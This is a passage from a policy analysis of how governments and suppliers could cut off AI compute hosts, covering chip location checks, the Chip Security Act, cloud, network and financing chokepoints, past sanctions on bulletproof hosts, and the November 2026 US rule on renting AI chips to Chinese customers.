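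Fleet Intelligence has no such mechanism. A related idea in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* is geofencing, which restricts what a chip can do outside set boundaries. Either mechanism would probably have to be built into new chips, so hosts would keep the unrestricted ones they already have. But if all new chips needed licences and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the older chips would provide 40% of the world's AI computing power after one year and about 6% after three, even if none of them broke.

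### Withholding updates and repairs

A chip designer needs no new technology to refuse to update or repair a host's chips. The chips would keep running on their old firmware, but the host would miss fixes for faults and security holes, and in time the chips might not run the newest AI software.

The effect would probably be slow. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of error records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. The machines containing these GPUs were available 99.5% of the time, and many of the errors cleared after a reset or restart, which the host's own staff could do.

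Large training jobs are more vulnerable, because they use many chips at once and a fault in one can stop the whole job. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system needs 5 to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. A host that could not get repairs would use up its spares and have to run smaller jobs long before it ran out of working chips.

Withholding service might be more effective against chip factories, whose lithography machines need regular specialist servicing. Under the MATCH Act, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version banned such servicing outright, but negotiators softened it. Under the bill, factories would need continuing consent to have machines they already own serviced, but it targets chipmakers and would affect compute hosts only through the supply of new chips.

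### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July, congressional leaders were planning to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

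On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that this was the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congress had not yet passed the package in early December.

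The version that the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The term is broad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips abroad, signals from landmark servers, and anything else the Commerce Secretary approves. The department could therefore comply by having inspectors count the servers in data centres.

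In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, compares the committee's text with the original bill and finds that several deadlines have slipped. The original gave the Commerce Department 180 days for the first requirement. Stronger mechanisms might now take about four years, two for a study and two for the resulting rule. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", whereas nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. Under another clause, exporters or hosts would have to tell the department when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be.

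The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act cannot be read to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This answers Nvidia's public objection to kill switches, but it also means that hosts would not need continuing permission under the Act. The government would know more about where the chips were, but a host that lost its suppliers could still run every chip it had.

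### Security, trust and privacy

Nvidia's slogan against such measures is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The security worry is strongest for expiring licences, because anyone who stole the issuer's key or took over its systems might be able to stop chips worldwide, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. A location check is much less dangerous, since the chip only has to answer a signal.

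The chip industry has also argued that location checks might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later that it would make its own tool compulsory for many foreign hosts supports Foster's account, at least for the simpler kinds of check.

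Foreign buyers may object even if the technology works. A government that had approved a data centre on its territory might not want a US company to decide every 90 days whether the centre could stay open, especially during a trade dispute. Rudometkin, who broadly supports the new safeguards, was already worried that American rules were "vilifying an entire region" and burdening customers who had passed every check. An offshore bank has to accept similar treatment because no other country can offer it dollars on the same scale. A country hosting a data centre might be able to buy chips from another country with looser conditions, and strict conditions would give it a reason to try.

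Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence collects only machine readings, but these include how hard the chips are working, which can indicate whether a host is training a large model or has unused capacity. Nvidia also sells chips to that host's competitors. It has said that the data can support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, but it has not said whether it will share the data in other circumstances.

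Tech Policy Press makes a different objection, that a chip's location reveals little unless a regulator also knows who controls it. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers in the region or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and a location check would give the same result for both. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to ask the host who its customers are, and so would again depend on the host's records.

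## Cloud capacity, network links and finance as a chokepoint

A host can run its chips for years without further help from Nvidia, but it needs electricity, a network connection and a way to collect its fees every day. That daily need makes these services more like a correspondent account than chips are. However, most of them are easier to replace than chips, and many come from local companies that no G7 government can command.

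### Hosts that rent and hosts that own

Some hosts own no chips and resell capacity they rent from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or another large platform, often with software or support of their own. The platform can suspend a reseller's account as easily as a US bank can close an offshore bank's, which leaves the reseller with nothing to sell. Its customers lose access to the machines they were using, and perhaps any data they had not copied elsewhere.

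Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies don't rent out much of this computing power because they use it for their own models, search engines and advertising. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Meta has no cloud division. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China.

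The US government has authority over all five companies, so it could leave a banned reseller with few places to rent chips on a large scale. Keeping out the reseller's customers would be harder, because they could open accounts under other names. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how shell companies can hide a renter's owners, private networks can hide its location, and splitting a training job among several data centres can hide the job's full size from each of them. The platforms would face the same problem that US banks have with nested accounts.

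American law also gave the platforms little reason to investigate. Tan notes that as of May 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips even in data centres inside the United States. The remote access rule came six months later. Sanctions law was already stricter, since it bars American platforms from serving a company whose assets OFAC has blocked.

The remaining 29% of computing power belongs to other companies, including specialist hosts such as CoreWeave, which own their machines and compete with the large platforms. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Tencent could still have used those chips if Amazon and Microsoft had refused to deal with the provider.

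The platforms have influence over some specialist hosts because they are also customers of those hosts. Microsoft rents capacity from such hosts and passes it on to its own clients, and in 2024 it provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue. A host that depends so heavily on Microsoft would probably do what Microsoft asked. But a host that makes its money from customers who want to stay anonymous is unlikely to have Microsoft as a customer.

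### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A dispute in India in 2025 shows how quickly a platform can cut off a customer. On 18 July the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and Teams messaging. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences, and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension.

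Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, as the case came before the court.

Nayara, the refiner, was operating lawfully in India when Microsoft cut it off because of EU sanctions. So a platform may go further than its own government requires, much as banks do. But courts in the customer's country can also put pressure on a platform that wants to keep doing business there. Nayara lost office software that it could replace within days, but a reseller would find it much harder to replace several thousand AI chips.

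### Electricity, buildings and software

A host that owns its chips depends on a longer list of suppliers, who answer to different governments.

| Service | Usual suppliers | How hard to replace | Governments that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Local power company, or the host's own generators | Very hard | The host's own |
| Building | The host itself, or a landlord such as Equinix | Slow, because the chips must move | The host's own, and the landlord's |
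| Software | Nvidia and open-source projects | Installed copies keep working | United States, for updates and paid support |
| Network links | Local telecoms companies and international carriers | Easy while any carrier is willing | Each carrier's own |
| Payments | Banks, Visa and Mastercard | Hard for dollars and cards, easier for local currency | United States for dollars, others for their own currencies |
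| Loans | Investment funds, banks and sometimes Nvidia | Varies with the host's credit | Each lender's own |

Electricity is the hardest of these to do without. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about 7 megawatts at full power, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much as its chips do, so the host needs about 14 megawatts from the local grid or on-site generators. The host's own government can order the power company to disconnect the data centre, but it could just as well order the data centre to close. Foreign governments have little direct control over the power company or the data centre.

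Sanctions can disrupt a compute provider more if it rents its data centre space from a foreign company. Equinix and Digital Realty, both American, rent out space in data centres in many countries, and US sanctions could force them to evict a tenant. The tenant would keep its chips, but might need months to find another building with enough power and cooling.

Suppliers have less leverage through software. The host runs Nvidia's programs on its own servers, alongside free programs such as Linux and PyTorch, which anyone can download. Some commercial software stops working if it can't confirm its licence online, but a host that expects to be cut off can avoid relying on it.

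### McColo loses its carriers

The best-known case of a host losing its network links is McColo, a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. Its customers included the operators of several large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. Clayton (2009) says in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that complaints about the company had proved ineffective. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed its findings to McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both disconnected the company.

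The hijacked computers, scattered around the world, still worked but could no longer get instructions from the servers at McColo. Google saw spam fall by 70%, and Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reported that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low estimates came from companies that counted spam only after their filters had blocked most of what botnets sent.

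Four days later, McColo got back online through a nested connection, using a company that resold capacity on the network of Telia, a Swedish carrier. Telia noticed and ended the connection within hours, but by then the botnets had started sending spam again.

McColo's customers recovered from the shutdown better than the company did. In January 2009 Google (2009) reported that spam had grown by 156% since November. Spam had fallen by 70%, so this growth would put it at about three-quarters of its old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that it was back to its full volume by the second half of March. Some of the control servers moved to Russia. Many had earlier moved to McColo from another American host that went offline shortly before. Spamhaus also feared that the shutdown had disrupted police investigations of McColo's customers.

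A botnet's control program can run on almost any rented server, so its operator can move it in a day. Someone renting 5,000 AI chips would find it harder to move, because they would need another host with 5,000 to spare. But an AI host can also use its chips without an outside connection. Its staff could bring in the training data on disks and carry out the finished model the same way. Losing its network carriers would therefore ruin the host's rental business but wouldn't stop it from training its own model.

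Location also made McColo easy to cut off, since the company and its carriers did business in California. A data centre in Malaysia can buy its connection from a Malaysian telecoms company. To cut off the data centre, foreign carriers would have to block its internet addresses or threaten to disconnect the telecoms company and all its other customers.

### Hosts under sanctions in 2025

In 2025 several governments imposed financial sanctions on "bulletproof" hosts, which sell server space to criminals and ignore complaints about them. Australia, Britain and the United States sanctioned Zservers in February. According to Willkie (2025), Australia accused Zservers of providing the servers used to hold and release data stolen from millions of customers of Medibank, a health insurer.

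On 20 May, the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a British-registered hosting company, and its two Moldovan owners for helping Russian state-backed hackers. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes what the company did in the weeks before and after. By 13 April, most of one set of its Russian internet addresses had moved to a new Russian company, UFO Hosting. On 8 May, a Moldovan news outlet revealed that the EU planned to sanction the owners. Nine days after the sanctions took effect, Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, announced that it had ceased to exist and had handed everything to a new brand, THE.Hosting. That brand belonged to WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm.

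Recorded Future found "no significant or lasting disruption" to the business. It attributes this partly to the leak and partly to the EU's failure to sanction PQ.Hosting itself, although KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) says PQ.Hosting was on the list. A commenter on that article who monitors attacks on his own servers reported seeing much less malicious traffic from Stark, but said most of it had moved to other hosts.

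KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that WorkTitans reached the internet solely through another Dutch company, MIRhosting, whose operator was one of the two people who controlled WorkTitans. Relying on one carrier looked like a weakness, but the shared control made a refusal by MIRhosting unlikely. WorkTitans might have managed without MIRhosting anyway, since its entry in the European address register named ten networks with which it could exchange traffic.

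In May 2026 Dutch investigators arrested two men, searched two data centres and seized more than 800 servers. The Record reports that the authorities did not name the suspects or their companies, but journalists identified them as the men behind WorkTitans and MIRhosting. Moving to a new company had protected the business from sanctions, but it did not stop police from entering the data centres and seizing the servers.

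The Russian host Aeza also allegedly rebranded after governments sanctioned it in 2025, and allegedly moved equipment through front companies such as Hypercore, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. The US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore that November, on the same day that the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land (Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025)).

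An AI host could change its name just as cheaply, but replacing its equipment would be harder because thousands of AI chips cost far more than ordinary servers and need a large site.

### The banks behind spam

*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, found that banking was harder for spam sellers to replace than hosting. The researchers traced the business behind spam from the email to the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion links over three months, visited the linked shops, and placed more than 100 orders for products such as pills and counterfeit software. The 76 purchases for which they had payment records went through only 13 banks.

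Three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Sellers could buy a web address for under $1 and rent a server for as little as $30 a month from a host that ignored complaints, but a new bank account that accepted cards took days or weeks to set up. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain card payments with the banks that served spammers, wherever those banks were. Like Stiglitz, they wanted to put pressure on the Western end of the chain.

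The owners of several brands soon tried something similar. They bought counterfeits from the sellers, identified the banks that took the money, and complained to Visa and Mastercard, which could fine the banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports on orders the researchers placed with the same sellers over two years, including what happened to their next order after a seller stopped using a bank account.

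| Next order from the same seller | No complaint about the old account (185 accounts) | Complaint about the old account (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints often forced sellers to change banks, but orders failed only slightly more often than when nobody had complained. After complaints, 6 of 16 software orders failed, compared with 4 of 32 drug orders. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because it pursued every new account the sellers opened. One participant in a Russian forum wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed.

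Even a successful change of bank could be expensive. Banks commonly withheld 10% of a risky seller's income for three to six months as security, and a seller that had to leave could lose more than $1 million. Some surviving sellers began phoning new customers or demanding identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, which also put off real customers. Others disguised drug sales as sales of groceries or cosmetics. In 2010 nearly 90% of drug payments carried the correct code, but by the last two months of the study around 70% carried a false one.

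Card payments matter less to most AI hosts, whose large customers usually pay by bank transfer. Visa and Mastercard could hurt a marketplace that rents out single chips by the hour, but not a host whose only customer is a company like Tencent. Losing access to banks is a more serious threat to a large host. If OFAC blocked its assets, the host would lose its dollar payments and probably its accounts at many foreign banks. A host paid in yuan through a bank like Kunlun would be much safer.

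### Loans secured on chips

AI chips are expensive, and many specialist hosts borrow to buy them, offering the chips as security. If the host stops paying, the lender can take them. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023, from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, and arranged another $7.5 billion in 2024. Nvidia has also made very large funding commitments to specialist hosts, according to The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now*.

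A lender has the most power before it hands over the money. CoreWeave drew its loans in stages, and a lender that refuses the next stage can stop a host from expanding. Some lenders put loans on hold in November 2026, after the remote access rule came out. Loan agreements also typically require the borrower to obey sanctions and other laws, so a lender could in principle demand early repayment from a host that breaks them, even if the host already has its chips.

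In practice the lender may not want to use this power. Suppose a host buys $500 million of chips with a $400 million loan and repays $80 million a year, leaving interest aside. After two years it owes $240 million. If the resale value of the chips falls as fast as the price of computing power has since 2023, they are by then worth

$500 million ÷ 1.49² ≈ $225 million.

A lender that seized the chips would lose at least $15 million, plus the cost of removing and selling them, but might be repaid in full if it left the host alone. A US bank that drops an offshore bank, by contrast, loses only some fees. If demand for chips kept their prices up, the lender would lose less, but it would also have less power over the host, which could more easily borrow from someone else or sell some chips to pay off the debt.

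Sanctions could override the lender's reluctance, but only if the lender is subject to the law of a country that imposes them. If the chips were abroad, the lender would also need a local court's permission to seize them. A host backed by rich owners or a friendly government may not need to borrow.

### Which hosts are exposed

Resellers of American cloud capacity are by far the most exposed, because their supplier can switch them off in a day and the US government can order it to. The next most exposed are specialist hosts that are still growing on borrowed money, rent their buildings from American landlords and earn dollars from a few large Western customers. They would keep their chips after a cut-off, but many could not pay their debts for long.

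The host least vulnerable to a cutoff owns its chips outright, runs them in a country whose government supports it, buys power and network links from local companies, and gets paid in a currency that the G7 doesn't control. A company that uses its chips only for its own models is even less vulnerable, because it has no rental income to lose. Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover such internal use too, but a supplier's refusal would hardly affect a company like this.

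Hosts can also reduce their exposure to a cut-off over time by paying off their loans or finding domestic customers. The threat of a cut-off gives them a reason to do so, especially if they expect to break the rules. The hosts that remain most exposed are likely to be those with the closest ties to American companies, and most of these already have good commercial reasons to comply.

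## The US rule of November 2026 on renting out AI chips

On 19 November 2026 the United States began using chip suppliers against compute hosts in roughly the way it uses correspondent banks against foreign banks. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will rent out a lot of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies even if the host owns its building, buys its power locally and has no American lender.

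### How the rule came about

For years, US export law did not cover rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client note. A company in Shenzhen that could not legally buy an Nvidia H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia, because the chip never went to China.

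The Commerce Department first tried to find out who was renting AI chips, proposing in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that were training large AI models with potential for misuse. Commerce had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order it was partly based on. The rule would have applied only to American providers and their resellers, and would mostly have required them to provide information.

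The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, was far broader. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies and a three-year cap for most other countries equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were then unsure whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied. The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

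The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as well as their movement. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it was not yet law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among forthcoming legislation. The November rule does not depend on the Act because it controls the supply of the chip instead of the rental.

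The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following reports of, among other things, a relationship with someone linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang a week later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also cuts off foreign banks, through FinCEN and OFAC.

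### Who needs a licence

The new control is section 744.24 of the US export regulations. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan is about to sell 2,000 H100s to a host in Malaysia, which plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Singapore company whose parent company is in Beijing. Whether the server maker needs a licence under this section depends on the goods, the customer, the amount of computing power and what the server maker knows.

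The rule covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are often exempt from US export rules, but that exemption doesn't apply here. The United States also still claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, which is why the rule covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

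The customer's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule covers companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in US regulations), which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Singapore company counts as Chinese because its parent is in Beijing. The rule also covers indirect access, so it would still apply if there were a reseller between the host and the Chinese company.

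The amount of computing power has to exceed 12,000,000 TPP, and 1,000 H100s are enough.

The server maker must also have "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the host will use the chips in this way. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and the government can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look at the facts, so the server maker can't protect itself by not asking. The text of the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers "robustly", including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. In 2001 some US banks had a policy of not asking which other banks were using their accounts. A chip supplier with a similar policy would now take a large legal risk.

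If the server maker does know, it must apply for a licence. The bureau decides each application case by case, without the presumption of refusal that applies to many companies on the Entity List.

The control also applies after the chips are sold. If the host first rents them to Malaysian companies and switches to the Beijing group a year later, whoever makes the change, usually the data centre's owner or operator, needs the licence. This applies even if the host bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

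The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user. The bureau thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, could therefore rent chips abroad to recommend videos, but the host would need a licence before ByteDance could use the chips to train a large language model. The same chips can do both jobs, so the host would need some way to check that ByteDance was using them only to recommend videos.

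The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips to have a foreign factory make chips it has designed itself. Factories already have to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data centre chip unless the designer or the chip meets certain conditions. The new rule gives designers from countries that need licences fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

The rule doesn't cover most of what a rogue host might do. A host could rent 10,000 chips to a London company without checking who owned it or what it was training. Section 744.24 would apply only if the host knew that a listed country was involved or was avoiding finding out.

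### How much is 12 million TPP?

Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how fast a chip can calculate, adjusted for the precision of its calculations:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

If a chip works at several levels of precision, the highest result counts. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold by this gives

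12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The table applies the same division to other common chips, using their makers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | About 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | About 758 |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | About 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 333 |

Nvidia sells some of its newer chips in racks of 72, and a customer who rents five of these racks exceeds the threshold. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent agreed to use at a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 come to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. Section 744.24 applies to data centres in Japan even though Japan is a close American ally.

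The limit is low compared with the largest training runs, which use more than a hundred thousand chips, but it still allows a fair amount of work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with equal TPP. On 757 H800s, just under the limit, the same training would take about five months instead of two. V3 was an old model by late 2026, so a customer below the limit could repeat past work but not keep up with the leading developers.

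A host can't necessarily stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because the rule adds up the TPP of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a host rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia, each site supplies 7.9 million TPP. If the sites are linked, their combined 15.8 million TPP means the host needs a licence.

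The rule's effect is less clear when a customer spreads its work among unrelated hosts. Ten hosts could each rent a Chinese company 700 H100s, giving it 7,000 in total, without any host crossing the limit. Training one model across ten sites with ordinary connections would be slow, but the company could use each site for a separate experiment or to run finished models. Connecting the sites might make them "linked", though the hosts might not know about each other.

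Before the rule, Nvidia capped Chinese business at 49% of the services its cloud partners offered, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Under that cap, a partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented about 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times as many as it can now rent to a single Chinese customer without a licence.

### Ninety days for existing hosts

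Many hosts already had large Chinese customers when the rule came out. To keep serving those customers above the limit, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. Hosts that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The bureau can't switch off chips that a host already has, so it threatens to block the host's next order. This threat matters much less to a host that has no plans to expand and whose Chinese customer pays well.

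The bureau could also put the host on the Entity List. This would make suppliers, customers and lenders wary of dealing with the host, but the customer whose business led to the listing might keep paying it.

### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule extends the licence requirement to chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass chips on. Chips for China, Russia and much of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed licences. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

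In these five countries, the licence requirement doesn't depend on who the buyer's customers are. A Malaysian host needs a licence for every advanced chip, even if it rents only to Malaysian hospitals. Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Although section 744.24 applies to both, Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without applying, while a local competitor has to apply and wait.

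The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage. The argument for the exemption is that the US government can more easily reach a company headquartered in the United States, as with the Cayman branch of a New York bank. But this argument holds only if American companies are less likely to let chips or computing power leak to restricted customers, which their location alone doesn't show.

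The bureau says it will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips, or give them a worse status in the US export system. It may put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. The FATF presses governments in a similar way, but it publishes the standard it uses and draws up an action plan with each country it lists. The November rule doesn't define toleration or set out how a country can get off the list of five.

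### Compared with a bank cut-off

The closest banking equivalent is the Treasury's power under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act to bar a foreign bank from US correspondent accounts.

| | Section 311 ban on a bank | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | US banks that hold the accounts | Anyone who supplies or transfers the chips, including foreign companies and the host itself |
| What the target loses | Dollar payments through US banks | New chips, unless the supplier gets a licence |
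| What the target keeps | Almost nothing it can use in dollars | All the chips it already has |
| Whom the government names | A particular bank | Five countries and a class of customers, but no particular hosts |
| When others can comment | Before the ban becomes final | After the rule takes effect |
| How the target gets back in | FinCEN has to withdraw the ban | The host gets a licence, drops the customer or cuts its use below the limit |

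Liability is broader for chips than for correspondent banking, and some of the penalties are larger. A US bank's fine for a single breach is limited to $1 million, but civil fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction. A company that shipped $50 million of servers without a licence could therefore be fined $100 million.

But the US government can't collect a fine so easily from a host with no office, money or staff in the United States. The bank rules avoid this problem by binding the New York bank instead. Section 744.24 works similarly for new chips, because Nvidia and the large server makers can't realistically ignore US law. For chips already in the data centre, the government has to rely on the host to apply for a licence or turn its customer away.

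The November rule doesn't name hosts, so customers and lenders have to guess which ones will lose their supplies, and may avoid innocent ones. When FinCEN accused ABLV, by contrast, depositors knew which bank was in trouble and withdrew their money at once. But not naming hosts also means that the government doesn't have to build a case against each one, and that a host can't escape by changing its name, as Stark Industries did after the EU sanctioned it.

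The US government named individual companies on the Entity List. In November it added Megaspeed and six affiliates, and Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host these companies, rent them capacity or do any other business with them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Because Malaysia's order covered hosting and renting as well as the supply of chips, it could cut the companies off from data centres they were already using.

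Hosts have less protection than foreign banks when restrictions are imposed. A full section 311 ban on correspondent accounts begins with a proposal, and FBME persuaded a judge to suspend one on procedural grounds. The export control law of 2018 exempts rules like this one from the usual requirement to hear comments first and from most of the usual grounds for court review. But a host can get out of the restrictions more easily. Banco Delta Asia waited 13 years for FinCEN to lift its ban, while a host can comply with section 744.24 as soon as it gives up enough of its Chinese business. In the five listed countries, it still needs a licence for new chips.

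### The first weeks

Nvidia reacted within a week by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Dell and Supermicro told customers that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The reported halt did not include Brazil, the fifth country.

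Much of this may just be compliance, because buyers in these countries now need licences unless they have an American parent. If Nvidia was also holding back servers that didn't need a licence, it was doing what banks do when they drop a whole country to avoid checking each customer. In either case, Nvidia gave up some sales to avoid a legal risk. It had a lot of revenue at stake, since its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion in 2025, although this included some sales to Taiwan and China.

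Lenders had started to withdraw before the rule came out. On 13 November, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months while they waited for Washington to clarify its position. An executive at a local investment bank said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". Shares in YTL Power, the parent of an Nvidia partner in Malaysia, had fallen by an eighth that week as investors worried about its dealings with Megaspeed. The rule's text can't have caused these losses, but they show that lenders, like ABLV's depositors, may not wait for the government to act.

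Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to rent advanced chips to ByteDance. TechSpot reports that some bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and that ByteDance might drop the deal. Unlike a host that already has its chips, Aolani needed both the loan and the chip delivery, so either its lenders or its suppliers could stop the project.

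Hosts that had signed Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. Selling makes sense for a host that expects to lose its main tenant and can't replace the rent, but it doesn't reduce the world's supply of computing power. The rule achieves its aim if the buyer is a careful host with no Chinese customers, while a sale to a less careful host just makes the chips harder to trace. A sale within the country or to another country may itself need a licence, which should help if the seller applies for one.

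These events show that the threat frightened suppliers, lenders and hosts, but not yet how much computing power Chinese companies have lost. The 90 days had not run out by early December, so existing rentals could continue, and a stalled project cuts future supply without removing chips customers already use.

### How Malaysia responded

Malaysia has the most visible dilemma of the five countries. It would lose business if it enforced the rule strictly, but its data centres can't grow without American chips. Data centres made up 43.9% of the investment its government approved in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.4% in 2021. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. One megawatt can run about 758 H100s, including cooling and other equipment.

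Malaysia's government initially went along with the rule. On 18 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and what the rule meant for services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

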